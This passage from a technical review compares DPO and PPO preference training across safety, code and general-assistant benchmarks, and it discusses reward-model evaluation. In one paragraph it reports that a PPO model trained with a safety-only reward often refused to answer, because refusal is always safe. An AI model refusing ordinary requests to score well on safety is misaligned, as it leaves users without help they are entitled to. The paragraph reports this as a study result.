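| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
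| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

DPO did badly when it started from a model that had not been trained on responses like those in the preference data. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised its safety rate by 16 points. The same extra step hardly changed PPO's safety rate, although its helpfulness rose.

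Filtering the preference pairs made DPO safer still. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe also made it more helpful. Its helpfulness score rose to 2.46, above the 1.69 of PPO trained from the Alpaca model, though its safety rate was far lower than PPO's. When pairs with two safe responses were removed too, no labels based on helpfulness remained, and DPO's helpfulness fell to −2.86.

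In iterative DPO, the model fine-tuned on safe responses generated new ones, a learned reward model labelled them, and the model trained in each round became the reference model for the next. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate after two rounds, but its helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, slightly below that of the original Alpaca model. Iterative DPO also had fresh responses and a reward model, so these cannot fully explain PPO's advantage in helpfulness. The two methods still differed in their loss and in how often they refreshed the responses. Results with the older Llama-1-7B were similar, with iterative DPO slightly safer than PPO (100.0% against 98.6%) but much less helpful (−2.79 against +0.66).

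DPO beat PPO in one supplementary experiment, contrary to the claim that PPO won every time. When Xu and colleagues filtered out both kinds of pair, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, its harm score was −4.51 and its safety rate was 94.9%. DPO did better on all three measures with the same filtering. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model had learned only about safety, so the PPO model often refused to answer, which is always safe. The main SafeRLHF comparison avoids this problem by training PPO on the full data and DPO on the filtered data, so the two methods did not use the same pairs. When they removed only the pairs of two unsafe responses, PPO was well ahead, with a helpfulness score of 5.88 and a safety rate of 92.6%.

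### Code: PPO improved and DPO collapsed

APPS provides tests but no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO there. The model generated five programs for each problem, and the tests marked each one correct or incorrect. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the chosen response.

| Code Llama model | Method | Introductory, pass@5 | Interview, pass@5 | Competition, pass@5 |
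|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every model size and difficulty level. PPO did slightly worse than SFT at 7B, gained a few points at 13B, and more than doubled the score on competition problems at 34B. PPO probably helped larger models more because it can reinforce a correct program only after the policy has written one, which a weak model seldom does on hard problems.

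On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues used only the 34B model. They report 10@1k, for which they sample 1,000 programs per problem from the model, run them on the public tests, and submit ten to the hidden tests.

| Method | Validation set, 10@1k | Test set, 10@1k |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

PPO's score of 22.4% also beat the 16.4% of AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier 41-billion-parameter system. After one pass over its training data, the DPO model solved no problems and produced many meaningless code fragments.

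### What the collapse says about the loss and about the data

The DPO and PPO runs learned from very different data, so the 0.0% does not prove that the DPO loss cannot teach a model to program. PPO generated new programs throughout training and received test results for each. Xu and colleagues built the DPO pairs from correct and incorrect programs supplied with CodeContests, which the policy had not written. The meaningless fragments are what one would expect if probability had moved from both programs in each pair to text that DPO never samples. They also fit Xu and colleagues' theorem that DPO can favour responses outside its data.

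A smaller experiment on APPS points to the same mismatch. DPO's average pass@5 was 12.8% when the reference was the 13B model fine-tuned on APPS, but 0.24% when it was the pretrained Code Llama model, which was further from the preference data. PPO scored 15.1% with the fine-tuned model and 13.8% with the pretrained one. The loss was the same in both DPO runs, so the near-total collapse depended on the starting model.

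Iterative DPO is a better test of the loss because it used the model's own programs, and it still failed to improve on SFT. But its data was also flawed, because the procedure borrowed a solution from the dataset when all five of the model's programs for a problem failed. The 34B SFT model's pass@5 scores, which measure the chance that at least one of five programs is correct, indicate how often this would have happened. On problems like those in the test set, all five would fail for 61% of introductory problems, 90% of interview problems and 96% of competition problems. The shares may have been lower on the training problems, but many pairs must have compared a dataset solution with a failed program by the model. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair by learning to tell the two styles apart, without learning what makes a program correct.

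Training length and compute also differed. PPO ran for 16 passes over the problems and DPO for one, and Xu and colleagues mention using validation results to choose a checkpoint only for PPO. They stopped DPO after one pass because it was already making the model worse, so a longer run is unlikely to have helped. PPO's extra computation may still explain part of its gain over SFT. PPO's reference model was also updated during training, which let the trained model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would have.

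The CodeContests result is therefore good evidence that DPO on stored programs can ruin a working code model, at least with these settings. It is much weaker evidence about the DPO loss itself. Testing the loss would require training DPO and PPO on equally fresh programs with the same test results. Lanchantin and colleagues later ran that kind of comparison on mathematics, and DPO with frequently refreshed responses came close to GRPO.

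### Later code studies did not repeat the collapse

Several later studies used DPO to train models on programs that tests had labelled, and none reports anything like a fall to zero. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) did so on APPS itself, and its DPO model reached a pass@1 of 36.2% on introductory problems, 13.3% on interview problems and 5.3% on competition problems. Xu and colleagues' 34B iterative DPO model scored lower at all three levels despite having five attempts per problem. The base models differ, so the gap does not show which DPO recipe was better, but a model trained with DPO can evidently still solve APPS problems.

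The most recent example is *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used DPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on problems from APPS and a similar dataset, TACO. The model wrote eight candidate solutions per problem, and the researchers kept at most one that passed the tests and one that failed. DPO left the model's scores unchanged or slightly higher. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score rose from 68.9% to 69.5%, a difference of one problem.

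This result shows stable training more than success, and the conditions favored stability. The model had already been through extensive post-training, the learning rate was half of Xu and colleagues', and the run updated only a small set of added weights. The candidate programs also filled in function outlines from reference solutions, which kept them closer to correct than unaided attempts would have been. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Nechnech and colleagues used only the model's own candidates, because adding programs from other sources lowered performance.

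*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tests the effect of the programs' source more directly, by comparing DPO on pairs written by the policy with DPO on pairs written by another model, using unit tests to label both. Training on the policy's own pairs gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. This supports the view that mismatched data hurt DPO on code. But the models trained on another model's programs still solved most of the problems, so a mismatch alone does not cause a collapse.

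DPO can work even with stored human solutions. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to make programs run faster and use less memory. Their DPO pairs contrasted efficient and inefficient solutions from a dataset of human submissions. After four rounds of revising its code at test time, the DPO model solved 51.7% of problems, compared with 48.3% for an SFT model and 57.0% for a GRPO model. The base model solved 28.0% without further training or revision. It is unclear why training on stored programs worked here but failed badly on CodeContests. One difference is that these pairs ranked solutions by efficiency, whereas Xu and colleagues' pairs set correct programs against incorrect ones.

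DPO's small gains on code may have a separate cause. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that a correct program and a faulty one often share most of their tokens, so a loss over whole programs does little to show which tokens matter. Its method compares successive versions of a program during debugging and concentrates the penalty on the faulty part. This problem should be worst when the paired programs are nearly identical, so it probably explains the small gains better than it explains DPO's score of zero on CodeContests.

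Few of these studies included an online method. *CodeDPO* (2024), which builds preference pairs from code the model generates and validates itself, acknowledges that it does not thoroughly compare its method with newer reinforcement learning techniques.

*SWE-Dev* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and PPO on the same 2,000 tasks, each of which involves adding a feature to an existing code repository. PPO's reward was the share of tests a solution passed.

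| | Easy, pass@1 | Hard, pass@1 | Easy, pass@3 | Hard, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.7% | 6.7% | 33.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 9.8% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| PPO | 28.3% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 14.3% |

In *SWE-Dev*, PPO led DPO by about two points at pass@1, but DPO was marginally ahead on the hard tasks with three attempts. These gaps amount to a handful of problems, since the whole test set has 500 tasks. *SWE-Dev* does not specify who wrote the programs in its DPO pairs, and the two runs differed in batch size and learning rate. The amount of data mattered more than the method. SFT on a larger training set reached 36.9% on easy tasks and 18.9% on hard ones.

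*Afterburner* found a wider gap, especially in program speed. On average, programs from its GRPO model ran faster than 40.8% of human solutions, compared with 28.5% for its DPO model. The GRPO model also kept improving over further rounds of revision, while the DPO model levelled off. Du and colleagues attribute this to learning from execution feedback. But the GRPO model was first trained on about 2,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasoned before giving code, and its later training rewarded that format. The DPO model started from the SFT model and learned from pairs of finished programs. Online training, the extra reasoning, or both could have produced the difference.

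Online methods still fail on some smaller models, as PPO did on Code Llama 7B. *CodeRL+* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B worse at writing code. Adding training on how programs execute raised the average score 11.2 points above that GRPO run.

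## DPO and PPO on the same labelled data for general assistants

In the code experiments, DPO and PPO learned from very different programs, so it was hard to attribute the gaps between them to the training method. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (June 2024) reduced that ambiguity for general assistants by training both methods on the same preference pairs. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher on a 100-point scale.

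### Five datasets and one starting model

Every run in the main comparison started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on instructions. For DPO, the researchers trained this model directly on a preference dataset. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs, with no other labels, then ran PPO on the prompts from that dataset.

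They repeated this with five datasets. The StackExchange pairs came from the web, HH and Chatbot Arena contained people's choices, and Nectar and UltraFeedback contained judgments by AI models. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

Eleven benchmarks covered six categories:

- Factuality: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.
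- Reasoning: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard.
- Coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
- Safety: ToxiGen and XSTest.
- Instruction following: both versions of AlpacaEval, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys explicit constraints.

The overall score averages the six categories, so TruthfulQA counts for a sixth of it and GSM8K for a twelfth.

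The researchers tuned both methods in pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback. They tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and several KL coefficients and batch sizes for PPO, then kept one setting per method for all five datasets.

### A small lead with uneven sources

PPO had the higher overall score on every dataset. The last six columns below give PPO's score minus DPO's.

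| Dataset | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
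| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset made the SFT model less safe with both methods, lowering its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The researchers suspect that Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores averaged 0.2 points below DPO's.

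PPO's average gain over DPO in reasoning depends almost as heavily on one dataset, Nectar. Without it, the gain shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3. Nectar also accounts for most of PPO's loss in truthfulness, although PPO also scored lower than DPO on truthfulness with three other datasets.

Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO in every comparison. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, while the DPO models averaged 43.5 and the PPO models 46.4, so more than half of PPO's average lead comes from DPO lowering the SFT model's score. The DPO model trained on Nectar dropped the most, to 39.0.

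The near-zero average difference in instruction following combines opposite results on different benchmarks. PPO models beat DPO models by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, so they must have done worse on IFEval. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval responses, while IFEval uses mechanical checks. Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, called the PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" in *RLHF roundup*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, and warned against trusting their high AlpacaEval scores.

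Both methods produced their best models with UltraFeedback, where PPO led DPO by 1.2 points, tied with Chatbot Arena for the largest gap. The gap was smallest on HH, a weaker dataset. These scores do not support the interpretation in a later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that the study shows DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

### PPO models showed their working more often

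The researchers noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on mathematics and reasoning problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest this may explain the gain in reasoning. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised the SFT model's GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 53%.

Under this explanation, PPO mostly brought out an ability the SFT model already had. The flat factuality scores fit the explanation, since writing out steps helps more with arithmetic than with recalling facts. If it is right, the mathematics gain should be smaller for a starting model that already writes out its reasoning, as many newer models do. Developers could also use SFT to teach a model to write out its reasoning, then run DPO instead of PPO. The researchers did not test the explanation, for example by making both models reason at equal length.

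*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) offers some indirect support. It compared models trained to write out their thinking before answering with models trained to answer directly, using the same reward model for both. The thinking models did much better on chat benchmarks with each of the two reward models tested. How much a model writes before answering can therefore change its scores considerably, even with the same reward model.

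### Whether 0.7 points exceeds the noise

The researchers trained one model for each combination of method and dataset because of the cost. They report that PPO's average advantage is statistically significant in a paired t-test at the 5% level. The five overall differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, and a paired test on these alone gives a p-value of about 0.04. A cruder test that counts only wins gives weaker evidence for PPO, because one method would win all five comparisons about one time in sixteen if the two were equally good.

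Both calculations treat the five comparisons as independent, but the runs shared a starting model, benchmarks and settings. The significance test therefore supports a lead for PPO in this setup. It is weaker evidence about other models, and it can't show that a lead of 0.1 on HH or 0.3 on Nectar is real.

Repeated runs would give a better idea of the noise, and a few relevant scores are available. An appendix to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lists 61.7 for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. The lower score would cut PPO's lead on that dataset from 1.2 points to 0.7. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) repeated SFT with different random seeds. Their five 8-billion-parameter models had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but their three 70-billion-parameter models ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

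PPO may well vary more between runs than SFT, which has no sampling step. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds per method and compared the resulting changes in the model's weights. The average cosine similarity between changes from different runs was at least 0.998 for DPO and between 0.87 and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 means the same direction. Models with different weights can still score alike, but this is a reason to want several PPO runs before believing a difference of half a point.

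PPO also came out ahead when the researchers switched to Llama 3 8B and trained on UltraFeedback, scoring 64.9 to DPO's 64.1, although one sentence in the paper swaps the scores. The lead was about as large as before but came from different skills. PPO scored 5.6 points higher than DPO on instruction following, 1.8 lower on truthfulness and within a point of it elsewhere. PPO's overall advantage seems more repeatable than its advantage in any one skill.

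### What "the same data" leaves unequal

Both methods used the same labelled pairs, prompts and starting model, but not the same amount of training. DPO training made three passes over the pairs, while PPO training made one pass over the prompts and used up to 60,908 new responses that were not used in DPO training. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of those responses from the effects of the loss or the reward model.

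PPO used far more compute than DPO. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on a large pod of Google's TPU chips, after about ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. The researchers had reason to stop PPO when they did, because they found that longer training did not help and sometimes made the run collapse. They did not give DPO a comparable amount of compute, for example to generate and label new pairs.

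Equal numbers of labels also put DPO at a disadvantage whenever more labels are available. The researchers had trained DPO on the uncut datasets in a separate experiment:

| Dataset | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, all pairs | Size of full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 500,000 |
| HH | 57.9 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 158,530 |
| Nectar | 58.7 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 180,099 |

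DPO on all the pairs beat PPO on the sample in each case, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. PPO would probably have improved with more pairs too, and these margins are as vulnerable to noise as the others. But at the speed reported for UltraFeedback, DPO on three times as many pairs would take about 27 hours, roughly a third of the time PPO needed for the smaller set. PPO's small lead at equal data may not be relevant to a developer who already has the labels and is short of compute.

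### Tülu 3 did not reproduce the lead

Before the 2024 study, Lambert had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average. The study found a much smaller gap. He also wrote in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO with base models other than Llama 2 had gone less well. Later that year, he and several of the same researchers compared the methods again while developing Tülu 3, a family of open assistants based on the stronger Llama 3.1.

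The first comparison used an early Tülu 3 SFT model and UltraFeedback. It included two variants of DPO. SimPO does without a reference model. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so the margin inside the loss becomes

$$\beta\left(\frac{h_\theta(x,y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{h_\theta(x,y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

Dividing each log-ratio by the response's token count keeps a long response from building up a large log-ratio merely by having more tokens. It also makes the values much smaller, so length-normalized DPO needs a larger $\beta$. For example, a log-ratio of +2 contributes 0.2 to the ordinary DPO margin when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the response has 200 tokens, the same log-ratio contributes only 0.05 to the normalized margin, even when $\beta$ is 5.

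| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The better PPO run scored 0.3 points above ordinary DPO and 1.8 points below the best length-normalized DPO run. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model. These averages come from a different set of benchmarks than the Tülu 2 scores, so the two cannot be compared.

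However, length-normalized DPO had six runs and PPO only two, both with settings carried over from the Tülu 2 study. The median score of the six was about 55.5, the same as PPO's better run. The winning run made one pass over the data, and an otherwise identical run with three passes scored 53.4. Ordinary DPO had only one run, with three passes, so it may also have been overtrained. The table is good evidence that settings can matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO, but weak evidence about which method is better when both are well tuned.

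Lambert and colleagues ran a more careful comparison later in development. They trained a reward model on one of their own preference mixes and gave PPO the same prompts that DPO had used. This time they tuned PPO over four KL coefficients and two learning-rate warm-up schedules. Its average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

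Lambert and colleagues describe this as an untuned setup for PPO, since they trained the reward model once and did not try to improve it. They had also used DPO to choose their data mixtures, so they had in effect selected pairs that suited DPO. PPO might have scored higher than DPO with a better reward model or with data chosen for it, and they say that more compute or tuning could well have raised its score. They kept DPO for preference training because it took fewer resources and because reward models are hard to evaluate, since a high score on a reward-model benchmark does not reliably lead to a better policy. They used PPO mainly for tasks with verifiable answers.

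### Other teams reached different conclusions

Online training has sometimes shown a larger advantage in work on larger models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) applied DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler online method without PPO's clipping, to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. DPO trained on the dataset's pairs, while PPO and REINFORCE used its prompts with a reward model. The researchers ran two rounds of PPO, starting the second from the best checkpoint of the first, and tried three versions of the DPO loss.

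*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) then chose RLOO, the group-based relative of REINFORCE that had done well in *Back to Basics*, because earlier work, apparently that same study, had found it substantially better than both PPO and DPO with similar reward models and preference data. If so, the result is as much evidence against PPO as against DPO. RLOO raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. That gain is over the starting model, so it doesn't show how much DPO would have improved the same model.

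The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, reports the opposite result. The team trained a Polish reward model and ran PPO against it, but PPO brought no improvement over DPO. They settled on DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. This penalty addresses the drift in probability that Lambert demonstrated with Olmo. The result probably depends on the quality of the reward model as well as on PPO, since an online method can only reinforce what its reward model scores higher.

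## How much preference data, reward model, prompts and algorithm each contribute

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which found that PPO led DPO by 0.7 points on average, also varied the preference data, the reward model and the prompts on which PPO generates responses. It concluded that preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Later work supports the importance of data but casts doubt on the rest of that order.

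### How a factor study works

A factor study starts from one working pipeline, changes one part (a factor) and measures how far the final score moves. The difference is the factor's effect, but only at the settings chosen for the other factors. Two factors interact if changing one alters the effect of the other. Let $s(m,q)$ be the score of a policy trained with reward model $m$ on prompt set $q$. The interaction between switching to reward model $m'$ and switching to prompts $q'$ is

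$$\big[s(m',q') - s(m,q')\big] - \big[s(m',q) - s(m,q)\big]$$

The effects of two factors add up if the factors do not interact. If the interaction is large, neither factor has a single effect that could be ranked against others. Measuring the interaction takes four runs: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both.

Training on each of the 14 datasets with DPO and with four PPO setups (two reward-model sizes times two prompt sets) would have taken 70 runs, 56 of them with PPO. To avoid this many runs, the researchers compared the 14 datasets using only DPO, and tested reward models and prompts using only PPO. Every policy started from Tülu 2 13B, which scored 56.8 overall.

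### Preference data

The 14 datasets include two versions of UltraFeedback, which differ in how the preferred response was chosen. The last column below shows the overall score recalculated without the safety category.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Overall | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
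| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
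| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

The scores span 9.5 points, partly because training on either of the two Chatbot Arena datasets made the model much less safe. Without the safety category, the range shrinks to 5.5 points and the models trained on the Arena datasets both outscore the SFT model. UltraFeedback produced the largest gain, 4.2 points, but half of it came from TruthfulQA, where the model's score rose from 56.6 to 69.3. Factuality barely changed with any dataset.

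Both versions of UltraFeedback use GPT-4's ratings. In one, the preferred response is the one with the higher overall score. In the other, GPT-4 scores each response on several aspects, such as helpfulness, and the response with the higher average is preferred. The per-aspect version did better by 0.7 points. This is the best-controlled evidence for per-aspect labelling because both versions used the same prompts and pool of responses. A plausible reason is that averaging several scores cancels some of the error in each and separates responses that one coarse score would leave nearly tied, but the researchers did not test this. HelpSteer, which also uses per-aspect scores but from people, matched HH with about a seventeenth as many pairs.

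Other factors must explain the rest of UltraFeedback's lead. When the researchers trained on 10,000 prompts with responses from only strong, only middling or only weak models, the scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the responses made little difference. They concluded that accurate judgments matter more than good responses, but these runs did not vary the accuracy of the judgments. Subsets built from a single source of prompts scored between 56.7 and 58.9, and each did best in at least one category, so the variety of UltraFeedback's prompts probably helped too.

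### Better reward models, similar policies

In the reward-model experiment, the researchers trained reward models of two sizes on each of two training sets: UltraFeedback and a mix of 259,851 pairs from six datasets. They tested each reward model in three ways. First, they ran it on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Second, they used it for best-of-16 sampling, with every reward model choosing from the same 16 SFT responses to each prompt. Third, they ran PPO with it on UltraFeedback's prompts.

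| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | GSM8K after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from GSM8K alone. Two reported scores for the same PPO setup differ by half a point, which is almost as much as the whole gain. Of the four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy.

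The best-of-16 gains and the PPO scores are averages over different benchmarks, which exaggerates the contrast. But there is still a gap when both are measured on GSM8K. With the 70B UltraFeedback model, best-of-16 sampling raised accuracy from 46% to 67%, while PPO reached 58%. Best-of-16 needs 16 responses to every question, so the PPO policy takes much less compute to use.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found this when training GLM4-9B with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger reward model helped, but on four reasoning benchmarks PPO gained much less than best-of-N sampling did. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from size. Its largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best result on ArenaHard, especially after a correction for writing style. Smaller reward models gave noisier scores and needed a KL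 penalty and reshaped rewards to keep training stable. Similarly, in the 2024 study that compared 13B and 70B reward models, weakening the KL penalty hurt policies trained with the 13B model much more. Larger reward models may therefore help partly by making PPO easier to tune.

### Why a better benchmark score need not give a better policy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models' benchmark scores relate to the performance of policies trained with them. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled them with nine reward models and trained one DPO policy on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 blind votes. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would be expected to win about 56% of direct votes against the worst. The starting model scored 1178, so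 training with some of the reward models brought no visible benefit.

Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models and found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. They had chosen all nine from popular models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among high scorers may mean little. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of policy quality, and scores on their own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with it. With only nine reward models, though, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

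In that experiment, the reward models only ranked responses. PPO also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a policy writes four responses, ordered from best to worst. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and reward model B scores them 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0. A ranks every pair correctly and B gets one pair wrong. But with the group mean as baseline, the best response has an advantage of 0.015 under A and 0.6 under B, so B pushes the policy toward it 40 times as hard. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would remove most of this difference.

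Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect through the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The time policy-gradient training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

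To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They compared five learned reward models with the true reward and with a version of it in which they had shrunk the gaps between rewards without changing any ranking. All seven rewards were on a common scale. The shrunken version ranked every response pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. The learned models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly, but they had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and raised the true reward faster. In the first couple of epochs, one learned model even did better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. Low variance therefore slows training, and low accuracy limits how far training can usefully go.

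Because $V$ depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a large effect of this kind. They ran PPO from Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and reported each run's best checkpoint. The starting model scored 54.1 and the Tülu 3 DPO model 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
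|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, matching prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, other prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, low-scoring | 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at picking responses but among the worst for PPO, although that model and Tülu 3 share a base model. Among reward models that matched the policy, one with a benchmark score of 50 worked as well for PPO as one with a score of 69. Benchmark scores can thus be used to rule out bad reward models, but not to identify the best one for PPO. It is unclear why the match matters so much, but part of the reason may be that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, as Malik and colleagues found.

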